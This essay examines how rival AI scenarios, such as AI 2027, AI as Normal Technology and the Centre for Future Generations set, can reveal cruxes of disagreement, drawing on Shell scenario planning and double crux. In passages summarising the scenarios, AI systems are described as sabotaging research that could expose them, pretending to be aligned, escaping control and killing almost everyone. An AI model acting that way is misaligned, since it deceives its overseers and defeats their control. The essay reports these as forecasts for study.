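# Writing competing AI scenarios to find where people disagree

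## What a crux is, and three ways to write rival scenarios

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about where it is going. Some expect AI systems to outdo humans at almost every task within a few years, and think people could lose control of them soon afterwards. Others expect something more like the spread of electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. Some of these people have begun to set out their expectations as scenarios, which are concrete, dated accounts of how the future could go, in which one event leads to the next. Planners in companies and ministries have long used scenarios to prepare for several futures at once. People who disagree about AI also use them to look for cruxes, the few questions on which their disagreement depends. They write rival scenarios, or answer each other's, and hope that comparing them will reveal the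 cruxes.

### Cruxes and their lookalikes

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the larger dispute. A shared crux would do that for both sides. The term comes from "double crux", a technique for disagreeing productively from the rationality community, a loose network of people who practise clearer reasoning in workshops and on the website LessWrong. Duncan Sabien wrote the original account of the technique for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs such workshops. CFAR uses school uniforms as an example to explain the idea.

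One person believes that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms (A), and another believes they should not. A second statement, B, might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. B is a double crux if they disagree about B too, the first person would give up A on learning that B is false, and the second would accept A on learning that B is true. The pair then agree that uniforms are a good idea if and only if they have this effect. They still disagree about uniforms, but a researcher could now study whether B is true, and CFAR counts finding such a question as progress even before anyone has studied it.

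Few real arguments are this simple. CFAR notes that a person may have about eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so that no single one is a crux. People can also be wrong about their own cruxes. In *Double Crux*, a later version for the CFAR handbook, Sabien acknowledges that two people may settle B and then discover that one of them has not changed their mind about A. Sabien also concedes that the technique had not yet been formally studied, so the case for it rests on the experience of people who teach and use it.

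The nearest thing to a shared crux in the dispute about AI is the arrival of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, and faster and cheaper. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, two teams with opposed expectations agree that life will not go on as normal if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about how likely that is. The AI 2027 team thinks it more likely than not, while the AI as Normal Technology team thinks it would mean that their own view had failed.

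So the two teams share an if-then statement, which is Sabien's test of success. The success is rather weak, though, because B should be closer to something observable than A is. Strong AGI barely is, since an AI that matches top people at everything would upend the economy almost by definition. The teams still need to find some C that makes strong AGI likely or unlikely. One candidate is whether AI can reach strong AGI once it automates AI research, as the first team believes, or needs slow feedback from the real world, as the doubters believe.

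People can also argue hard about something that is a crux for only one side, or for nobody. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing, interest surged in the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the two computer scientists who make up the doubting team. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these new sympathisers had possibly misunderstood them. Their argument rests on how slowly people and institutions take up new tools, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is mostly a one-sided crux. Scott Alexander, a blogger on the other team, treats it as a crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI's own design. They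 do add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it, so it is a small crux for them too.

Dramatic events can also look like cruxes when they are too unlikely to be useful. Suppose somebody gives a 5% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (human extinction, or something comparably permanent), and would raise that to 60% if an AI system killed a million people next year. If they think the killing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, they will almost certainly see a year without it, which would lower their 5% only to about 4.9%. A less dramatic question, such as whether AI can run a month-long research project without help, can be far more useful because either answer is reasonably likely. Forecasters have numerical measures that combine how far an answer would change someone's estimate with how likely that answer is.

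### Paired, branching and adversarial scenarios

Scenarios are useful for finding cruxes because people often cannot list their own. CFAR advises anyone stuck at "why?" to imagine the results instead. For example, someone who cannot explain why school uniforms are a good idea can start by describing the better school that would result, then gradually work out the causes they believe in. Writing a scenario of AI's future is the same exercise at greater length. A reader can compare it with a rival scenario and look for the branch point, the event or assumption where the two diverge. A branch point is only a candidate for a crux, because two scenarios can differ in many ways that would not change anyone's mind.

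Writers can set up the comparison in three ways. Paired scenarios are two or more full accounts of the same period that readers can compare point by point. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, contains five, which differ over whether AI-automated research brings rapid progress and whether one actor dominates. A branching scenario is one story that splits at a stated event into different continuations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* splits when a committee decides whether to slow down the leading AI project. An adversarial scenario is a reply to another scenario by people who reject it. An economist who finds *AI 2027* absurd, for instance, might retell the same months with the same AI agents on sale but most firms unable to do much with them. The AI Futures Project has asked for alternatives of this sort and, in its *About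 Us*, offers $2,500 for a high-quality one. Writers can also combine these forms, as CFG does by giving each of its five stories two endings.

A branching scenario keeps everything before the split the same. This makes the consequences of one choice easy to see but hides disagreements about the shared part. Both endings of AI 2027 depend on AI systems surpassing human researchers during 2027, so a reader who doubts that will learn little about their own cruxes by comparing the endings. The branches also don't have to be equally likely. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, finds only one of the endings realistic. He writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the other contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

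Paired scenarios need no shared beginning, but when one team writes both, they may contain no disagreement. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A as a counterpart to its first story, AI 2027. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the new story on the Effective Altruism Forum: the US and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. The team would like this to happen, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its call for an international deal and a "verified slowdown". Comparing the two stories shows what the team wants governments to change, but not why a skeptic doubts both. In the adversarial form, someone from the other camp at least chooses where the stories diverge, though they have the usual motive to choose a point where their own side looks good.

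### Two texts from April 2025

AI 2027 is a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The story begins in mid-2025 and moves in steps of several months until January 2027, when it starts going month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain puts its AI to work on AI research, and China steals one of its best models in February 2027. During that year, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at AI research. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. AIs that surpass all humans at all tasks appear only after the split.

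AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In their notes to the text, they say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad position. They present the whole scenario as an attempt at accurate prediction and recommend neither ending.

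AI 2027 is a modal scenario, meaning it follows roughly the single path its authors thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they put the chance of strong AGI at one half, were later than the date in the title. At publication, these were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen, according to the joint essay in Asterisk. The most likely path can still be improbable if many other paths share the remaining probability.

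"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is an essay of more than 15,000 words and contains no story. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it two weeks after AI 2027, a coincidence, since the date depended on a symposium there. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, with transformative effects that unfold over decades. They divide the route from invention to effect into four stages, each with its own speed limits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each: language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, individuals making simple apps are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software is the later adaptation.

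Because AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, the two conclude that society has many chances to shape them and need not worry so much about the speed of invention. They aim to describe the "median outcome" and do not try to attach probabilities to it. They say they are stating a worldview and do not try to answer every counterargument.

A story and an essay are hard to compare. Kokotajlo's team has often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer. They think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview, because human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. As an example, they cite a scenario Kokotajlo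 published in 2021. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate and report that he conceded its social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction.

That is a fair warning about what stories are good for, but it is weaker as an argument that nobody can write a story about a slow future. Lawsuits, reorganisations and failed software projects have dates too, and a scenario can expose its writer's assumptions even if it doesn't come true.

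The mismatch makes the two texts hard to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor give no sequence of dated events to set beside the one in AI 2027, so readers can't find the point where the two accounts diverge. Somebody has to write the missing story, and an outsider who does so may get the view wrong. The central estimates also differ in kind, since one is a most likely path and the other is a median outcome. The purposes differ too, as Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". If readers find AI 2027 more persuasive, it will be hard to tell whether the reasoning or the plot persuaded them.

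### Three claims, and the order of the work

Supporters and critics make three claims about rival scenarios, which could all be true. The first is that rival narratives reveal where people disagree. Kokotajlo's team write that describing the whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions, with public objections to them, let people judge years later who was right. These are writers' reports about their own thinking, and they leave open whether comparing scenarios also reveals what divides the writers from other people.

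The second claim is that rival narratives entrench each side in its views. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a tightly linked set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. They observe that on the speed of AI adoption, each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out. They are parties to the dispute themselves, and the evidence they had in mind was usage data. Their observation makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that narratives cause the growing certainty.

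The third claim is that vivid stories crowd out probabilities. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) described AI 2027 as predicting that AI agents would beat humans at virtually every task within two years, although a footnote to the scenario put the authors' medians later. In November 2025 the team added a note to the site's introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been only their most likely year.

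A group that wants the first effect without the other two needs to take six steps in order. First, it chooses which futures to write about, because comparing the stories cannot reveal a crux that none of them touches. Second, it writes the stories concretely enough that an opponent can object to a particular event. Third, it makes clear how likely each story is before circulating them, since readers who have absorbed a plot may never go back to a footnote about its probability. Fourth, it asks opponents which events they reject and why. Fifth, it turns their objections into questions that can be answered by a specific date. Sixth, it checks how the stories affected readers by comparing their beliefs before and after reading.

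## Choosing which futures to write

Planners in companies and governments have been choosing sets of futures for more than fifty years. Most of them wanted a plan that would work in any of those futures. People looking for cruxes can use much of the same procedure, but they need to choose futures that show where people disagree.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn made scenarios a serious tool in the 1950s, while he was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. He wanted officials to think through how a nuclear war might begin and end, a subject nobody had much experience with. In the 1960s he wrote about the year 2000, presenting a "surprise-free" future, in which existing trends continue, alongside variations on it.

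The oil company Shell borrowed Kahn's approach around 1970, first in its French subsidiary. Pierre Wack, a planner there who later ran scenario planning for the whole group, recounts in *Scenarios* (1985) that the French planners picked two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil rules, which favoured national companies. Two answers to each question gave four scenarios. These were little help because the planners had only combined obvious uncertainties, and the scenarios suggested obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

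The exercise did teach them to separate real uncertainties from what Wack calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, will cause flooding at Rishikesh within two days and in the cities downstream some days later. The distinction is also useful in disputes, because people can disagree about what is already settled. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to treat slow adoption of new tools as close to predetermined, while AI 2027 says capable enough AI could speed it up.

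By 1972 Wack's team had decided that a disruption of the oil supply was more or less predetermined. They had examined each producing country and found none with both ample reserves and a good use for the extra money, so none had much reason to pump as much oil as the world would want. Three of their six scenarios described responses to the disruption. The other three assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, because most Shell managers believed it would.

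The team called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. First, the necessary reserves would have to turn up in every oil region. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30% for any one region, but very small for all of them. (With four regions and independent luck, it would be under 1%.) Second, the producing countries would have to drain their only valuable resource to suit their customers. Third, there could be no disruption anywhere, since there would be no spare capacity to cover a war or an accident.

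This technique works well for finding cruxes. Wack's team wrote out what would have to happen for the managers' own expectation to come true, so a manager who still held it had to say which miracle he was counting on. But Wack says openly that the team wrote the story to destroy that expectation, and a manager might have replied that it required more oil than the world would need. To locate a disagreement fairly, the people who hold a view should list what it requires, and their opponents should say which requirements look miraculous.

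Wack reported less success than the legend suggests. Top management adopted the method, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months that followed. He concluded that he needed to change how managers pictured the world. He also came to think six scenarios were "far too many", and regretted not giving them proper names.

### The two-by-two grid

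The format that disappointed Wack in 1970 became the best-known way to choose scenarios. Consultants, some of them former Shell planners, turned it into a four-step routine.

A group starts by listing whatever it doesn't know that could matter. For AI over the next decade, the list might include whether AI systems can automate AI research, how quickly firms adopt them, whether the US and China cooperate, whether developers can control what their systems aim for, and what electricity will cost. The group then ranks each item by how much the answer would change the outcome, and by how uncertain the answer is. Anything important but fairly certain goes into the background of every story. From the items that rank high on both counts, the group picks two that don't depend much on each other. Finally it writes one story for each combination. With the speed of technical progress and the speed of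 adoption as the axes, the grid might look like this:

| | Quick adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Roughly the world of AI 2027 | AI outdoes experts in the laboratory while most offices change little |
| **Slow progress** | Something like today's tools reach every workplace | A long lull, with modest uses and disappointed investors |

Neighbouring worlds in the grid differ in one stated assumption, which makes it easier to find where people disagree. Someone who finds the top-left world absurd but the top-right one believable probably doubts quick adoption, not fast progress.

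The axes are supposed to be independent, but some people think very capable AI would spread through firms regardless of the firms' habits, in which case the top-right world could not last. A planner who wanted four tidy worlds would replace one of the axes, but a group looking for cruxes should keep the top-right world, because whether it can exist is one of the disagreements the group is trying to find.

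Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson, two scholars of scenario planning, distinguish two ways of using the matrix in a paper subtitled "Grid or frames?". Planners can use it as a grid, which generates four worlds mechanically from two variables, or they can treat the worlds as frames, which are different ways of seeing the same situation. Two people with different frames may not agree on which variables are important, so a grid that one of them draws up can leave out the other's main concern.

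People looking for cruxes want to change one thing at a time, which also conflicts with scenario planners' practice. Futurescreening (2015), summarizing work by Chermack and Coons on Wack's private papers, reports Wack's view that changing a single variable is not scenario planning, because in the real world one variable never changes alone. The reasonable compromise is to change one assumption at the start and let its consequences spread through the whole story.

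### Rivals writing together

One organisation usually writes the whole set of scenarios. But in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, while politicians were negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 people from political movements, trade unions, business and universities wrote a set together at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch. Adam Kahane, a planner from Shell, led the discussions.

The group replaced the two axes with three questions in sequence. They asked whether the parties would reach a settlement, whether the transition would be quick and decisive, and whether the new government's economic policies would be sustainable. No settlement gave Ostrich, in which the white government refused to face reality. A slow transition gave Lame Duck, in which a weak coalition could do very little. Unsustainable spending gave Icarus, in which a popular government soared and then crashed. Three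 yeses gave Flight of the Flamingos, in which everyone rose slowly together. Asking the questions in sequence produced four stories instead of the eight that a full grid would have needed.

Icarus is the interesting scenario because people on the left helped write it, and in it the policies many of their allies wanted end in ruin. Two of the participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank, and the government they served kept a tight hold on spending. Kahane and several participants credit Mont Fleur with some influence on this. They may well be right, but foreign investors and the collapse of the Soviet Union pushed policy in the same direction, and nobody properly compared views before and after the exercise. Critics on the left think that exercises of this kind mainly helped business talk the liberation movement out of redistribution.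 The group was also looking for common ground, and a group can reach agreement without learning what had divided it.

### Five futures for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank whose five scenarios came up in the previous section, documented its choices unusually well. According to its account of its method, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could sway major decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that seemed causally independent. Each became a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The other eight cover:

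- useful AI agents
- guardrails against misuse
- a reliable method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals)
- a narrow American lead over China
- a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else
- powerful open-weight models, which anybody can download
- a US–China race
- a binding international agreement

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers, threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped what remained into ten stories. Twenty outside experts commented before the team settled on the final five. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place these on a map with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. They say the axes are not precisely defined and the positions are approximate. The map is a reading aid, and the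 team did not use it to choose the scenarios.

The stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* divide as follows:

| Scenario | What it assumes | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable | A giant training run in 2027 disappoints (A bright winter) or succeeds (Decentralised mayhem) |
| Big AI | Agents are useful but need oversight, and a few US firms dominate | Europe builds a competitive alternative (The agent economy) or stays dependent on US firms (Silicon blackmail) |
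| Diplomacy | AI speeds up AI research, and an AI that escapes control in 2027 frightens governments into cooperating | Researchers learn to detect deceptive AI (Licensed utopia) or cannot (Unstable pause) |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret national projects | China invades Taiwan (Hot war) or blockades it (Multipolar world) |
| Take-off | AI systems take over their own development | The systems broadly serve human welfare (The cognitive revolution) or only pretended to (Loss of control) |

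The two axes show some disagreements clearly. Someone who thinks AI will soon automate AI research can compare the Take-off and Plateau scenarios to see how much follows from that belief. The Big AI scenario covers the concerns of people who worry more about corporate power than about runaway machines.

The map's two axes hide other disagreements. Diplomacy and Arms race both assume fast progress, and the team starts them with the same yearly growth in computing power, a factor of 3.25. The scenarios differ in whether a frightening incident makes governments cooperate and whether anyone can verify a deal, and neither axis measures that. Anybody who used the map alone would miss one of the main disputes in AI policy.

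The largest omission is adoption. The team left it out of the nine parameters because it classified quick uptake as "downstream", meaning that it depends heavily on what AI systems can do. Only Plateau assumes slow adoption from the outset, and in that scenario the technology stalls as well. In Take-off, adoption is faster than in any earlier technological revolution, and AI systems run entire organisations by 2030. So no scenario describes AI improving very fast while institutions take decades to absorb it, a future close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The published list of experts who commented includes Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI 2027 team, but not Narayanan or Kapoor.

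The filtering removed other positions. The team said it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because worlds with misuse seemed more useful to policymakers, not because the omitted worlds were unlikely. That makes sense for contingency planning, but advocates of open models will find their own expectation missing. The team also ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, so no scenario matches the view of readers who expect governments to race over quite ordinary AI.

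Some endings isolate a disagreement better than others. The endings of *Take-off* do this best, because they share everything up to early 2030 and differ in the AI systems' actual goals. However, nobody in the story can observe that difference until 2032, so no one could settle the disagreement in time. The endings of *Plateau* differ in several ways at once. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the big training run succeeds, its secrets leak to competitors, and hackers strip the safeguards from an open model. A reader who finds only *A bright winter* believable could be doubting any of these.

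### Two futures somebody wants

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, instead chose two futures that people often mention but rarely work out in practical detail. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios, which run to 2035, for its AI Pathways project. In the Tool AI pathway, powerful systems with little independence provide many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. In the d/acc pathway (short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many communities develop technologies that favour defence over attack. The institute describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions or endorsements, though it also attached forecasting questions to milestones in both.

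Both pathways are alternatives to a race towards AGI, and the race itself is not one of the stories. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), Erkers discusses how the two pathways could be combined, so they aren't rivals. Thirteen people gave interviews or comments on each pathway, and no name appears on both lists, so the project did not have advisers on one pathway debate the other.

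Still, people disagreed once they had something concrete to read. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred the Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader commenting on the Foresight Institute's announcement, who had run a survey on the same forum in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. The reply was that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement and might have answered differently about a permanent one. How long a Tool AI arrangement should last is a good candidate for a crux, which readers raised after the choice of scenarios had not.

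### Whether to attach probabilities

Planners in the Shell tradition usually decline to say how likely their scenarios are. Their best argument is that if one scenario gets 50% and the others share the rest, managers will plan for that one, and the planners have in effect produced a forecast. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats Wack's point that forecasts tend to fail when people need them most. Wack's example is the summer of 1981, when five prominent forecasters had a median prediction of 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take in each possibility and the decisions that lead there.

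This position is harder to keep in practice than it looks. Wack's team judged the disruption scenarios the most likely and used a 30% estimate to discredit the three miracles. The Brussels team rejected some combinations as implausible, and one of its main conclusions was that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Choosing a set of scenarios already involves judging how likely they are, so a planner who publishes no probabilities mostly hides that judgement from people who might dispute it.

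Forecasters also object to scenario sets without probabilities, and this objection matters more for finding cruxes. Suppose two readers agree that all five of the Brussels scenarios are possible, but one gives Plateau 60% and Take-off 2%, while the other gives Plateau 2% and Take-off 60%. They disagree sharply about what is likely, but an unweighted set wouldn't show them this. Two others might both give Take-off 30% and disagree only about which ending would follow. Readers can find these disagreements by comparing their own probabilities, so the scenario writers don't have to publish any. Nobody should give a probability to a whole story, because every added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. Readers can instead give probabilities for a broad class of worlds, or for defined questions like the nine parameters. A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, also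 called AI Pathways, combined four scenarios set in 2030 with probabilities from professional forecasters.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, objects to relying on single probabilities because one number mixes up chance with ignorance. He gives the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is one in six. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. Going by the visible sides alone, the probability is one in three.

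For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The usual probability is then C/(C+N), which leaves out ignorance. He applies this to a study in which a skeptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have the same C. The skeptics might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held these values, since nobody had asked them, and he reads their stated reasons as suggesting that their values of C did differ.

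Under Lohn's scheme, the same question can be a minor crux for one person and an enormous one for another even when both give the same probability of catastrophe, though he doesn't work out this consequence. For example, two people might both say 25%, one with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, the other with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and the rest ignorance. Both then see a study that gives 0.5 certainty against catastrophe and leaves the other half unknown. Under Dempster's rule, one of the two methods for combining evidence that Lohn explains, the first person falls to about 14% and the second to about 0.1%.

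Lohn concedes that the method's rules for combining experts' judgments can give different and sometimes strange answers, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He offers no test in which real experts used the three numbers. It is sensible for a group comparing scenarios to ask for a probability first, since everybody knows roughly what it means, and then ask two quick questions about how strong the evidence is on each side.

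### Choosing when the aim is cruxes

A planner who wants a robust strategy looks for large, important uncertainties, but someone looking for cruxes should choose the ones on which the two sides disagree. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan belongs in almost any set of scenarios for contingency planning, because it would disrupt the supply of AI chips. But if skeptics and worriers both give it a 10% chance, it can't explain why only one side is worried. So during the ranking step, before anyone writes a story, people from each camp should give a rough probability for each uncertainty. The axes should come from those where the probabilities differ widely and the answer would change somebody's mind about the larger question.

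The set also needs a surprise-free scenario for each camp, because the two sides of the AI dispute expect different futures. In Wack's experience such scenarios rarely came true, but he always included one because managers who saw only unfamiliar futures would reject the whole exercise. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* suggests asking what would have to be true for a given outcome to emerge. Each camp can ask that about the other's scenario, and the answers often supply better axes than the original list.

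Two worlds can show that people disagree, but usually not about what, because the worlds differ in too many respects. A full grid of every combination doubles in size with each new question. It takes less work to write one base world and one variation for each candidate crux, so that three candidates need four worlds instead of eight. This fails when the candidates interact. For example, slow adoption matters far more if AI is improving fast, so it is worth writing all four combinations of adoption speed and AI progress. People can't keep more than about five worlds in mind well enough to compare them.

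Three scenarios would be a good start for the dispute between the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor. In the first, AI automates AI research and the rest of the economy changes quickly. In the second, AI automates AI research but hospitals, courts and factories take decades to change. In the third, automated research stalls because it still needs slow feedback from the real world. The Brussels set lacks the second scenario, which is also where the two sides are most likely to disagree about what would happen next.

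## Writing a scenario that others can dispute and branch from

Most people have never written a scenario, so the AI Futures Project's workshop template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, is a good place to start. Each participant writes their own scenario, spending 35 minutes on the run-up to the first AGI and 40 on what follows. The organisers ask for a "genuine best guess", as specific as the writer can manage, and tell people not to write to entertain or to prove a point.

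### A first draft in 75 minutes

The template uses "AGI" in roughly the sense of strong AGI. The organisers suggest questions for the first 35 minutes:

- When does somebody create AGI, who is it, and how far behind are the others?
- What training method and safety techniques do they use?
- Who finds out soon afterwards, how, and what do they do about it?
- Does anybody steal the AGI or the technical secrets behind it?
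- What goals does the AGI have, if it has any?

They suggest these for the remaining 40:

- Do AGI systems automate AI research, and how much faster does it go?
- Does superintelligence follow, and how long does it take?
- How do the people with access to AGI use it, and when do they release it to the public?
- What happens between countries, and do they cooperate?
- What goals do the later systems have?
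- How does the story end for people on Earth, and who gets the resources of space?

The exercise is useful mainly because writers have to fit all their answers into one story. Suppose someone believes that AGI will arrive in 2028, that five companies are nearly tied, and that the winner will spend two years testing its system before using it. Each belief sounds reasonable on its own, but when the writer gets to 2029, they have to explain what the other four companies are doing during the testing.

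The template suits people who already expect AGI. A skeptic can say that AGI arrives in 2070, but the template has no question about how quickly firms adopt new tools, the issue Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. A mixed group should instead ask what happens by a fixed year, with or without AGI, and add a question about adoption. Participants should also get ten minutes at the end to mark the events they are least sure of, since the template has no place for probabilities or reasons. Organisers put all the scenarios in a shared folder, but writers can stay anonymous, which helps when the group includes well-known opponents.

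### From one workshop to AI 2027

Kokotajlo did an early version of this exercise at AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts the future of AI. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, he recalls a remote "vignettes workshop" where the organisers started a timer and everyone wrote a story about the future. He says his memory of it is rusty. He first dates the workshop to 2019, then remembers that his scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, probably started there.

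The participants understood the task in different ways. Kokotajlo and some others wrote timelines that began in the present and put dates on events. Many wrote fiction about a character, such as a day in somebody's life in 2035. A story like that can be perceptive, but it is hard to dispute because it usually leaves out how the world got there.

Kokotajlo then spent roughly two months, half-time, turning a couple of hours' work into the finished post. Writing year by year led him to ask what would happen once everybody talks to chatbots and asks about their feelings and opinions. Companies might respond by training the chatbots to give bland official answers, and users might then demand more personality. Readers can follow these steps and say which one they doubt.

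AI 2027 took much more work, by his estimate about five people working full-time for more than half a year. Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. When the team reached the stranger events of 2027, they paused to run tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs and decide what each would do.

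According to the AI Futures Project, a game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it thinks this is the last point at which the scenario is close to a robust prediction. The games then go in many directions. Sometimes the governments hardly react and the leading company ends up in charge, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

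Kokotajlo's favourite discovery from the games is the lie detector. Someone suggested asking the superhuman AIs to build a working one, which nobody on the team had considered. The US and China could then check a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. The president could also test his own officials for loyalty, which in that game led to a coup and a countercoup. The team considered using one game's events as the scenario, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from the games. The largest round of outside comments came at the end of December 2024, from a group that included staff from Congress and Washington think tanks, and the team spent the next couple of months revising the draft.

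AI 2027 also comes with long supplements that explain its forecasts. Their relation to the story varies, which matters to anybody who wants to dispute it:

- Romeo Dean forecast computing power early on, and the team put his numbers more or less directly into the story.
- For the AIs' goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely. The AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power. Lifland remembers giving this only 10% or 20%.
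- The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, came later and mostly explain what the team had already written. They did help to space out the milestones.

The story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had changed by the time of publication. Lifland says that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they mostly stayed where they were. A critic who finds a mistake in the timelines forecast has therefore found a problem with the team's reasoning, but the plot wasn't calculated from that forecast. Other writers can avoid some of this by settling the important dates and numbers before they write any scenes.

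### Where AI 2027 splits

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and sabotaging research that could expose it. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. China is only a few months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its own goals, and AIs gradually take over the work of companies, governments and factories. The US and China agree to hand power to a jointly designed AI, without realising that the AIs on both sides are misaligned. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its new systems turn out to share human goals, though the company has only a few months to check this.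 The US and China make a similar deal, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned.

Lifland says the team wrote two endings to show which decisions separate a good outcome from a bad one, to avoid looking more confident than it was, and to appeal to a wider audience. The team also tried to write a slowdown ending that would still work if aligning an AI took longer than two or three months, but every version needed political events that it found unrealistic. Lifland thinks this was valuable to learn. A writer who can't make an outcome plausible has found an assumption they hold strongly, so the failed attempts are good evidence of what the team believes. They are weaker evidence about the world, because other people might have written that ending more easily.

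AI 2027 branches on whether a committee slows down, but its good ending also requires that a few months be enough to align an AI. It has no ending in which the committee slows down and the new systems are misaligned anyway. That ending would help separate readers who doubt that officials would slow down from readers who doubt that slowing down would help. Without it, both groups can reject the slowdown ending and seem to agree.

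The team did eventually write about a long delay, in the US–China deal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* labels the adoption of the plan as a recommendation, which the team doesn't expect to happen, and what follows from the plan as a prediction. A critic who says the deal would collapse within two years therefore contradicts the team, while one who says Washington and Beijing would never sign it does not. Every scenario that mixes hopes with expectations should label which is which.

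### Changing one thing and saying so

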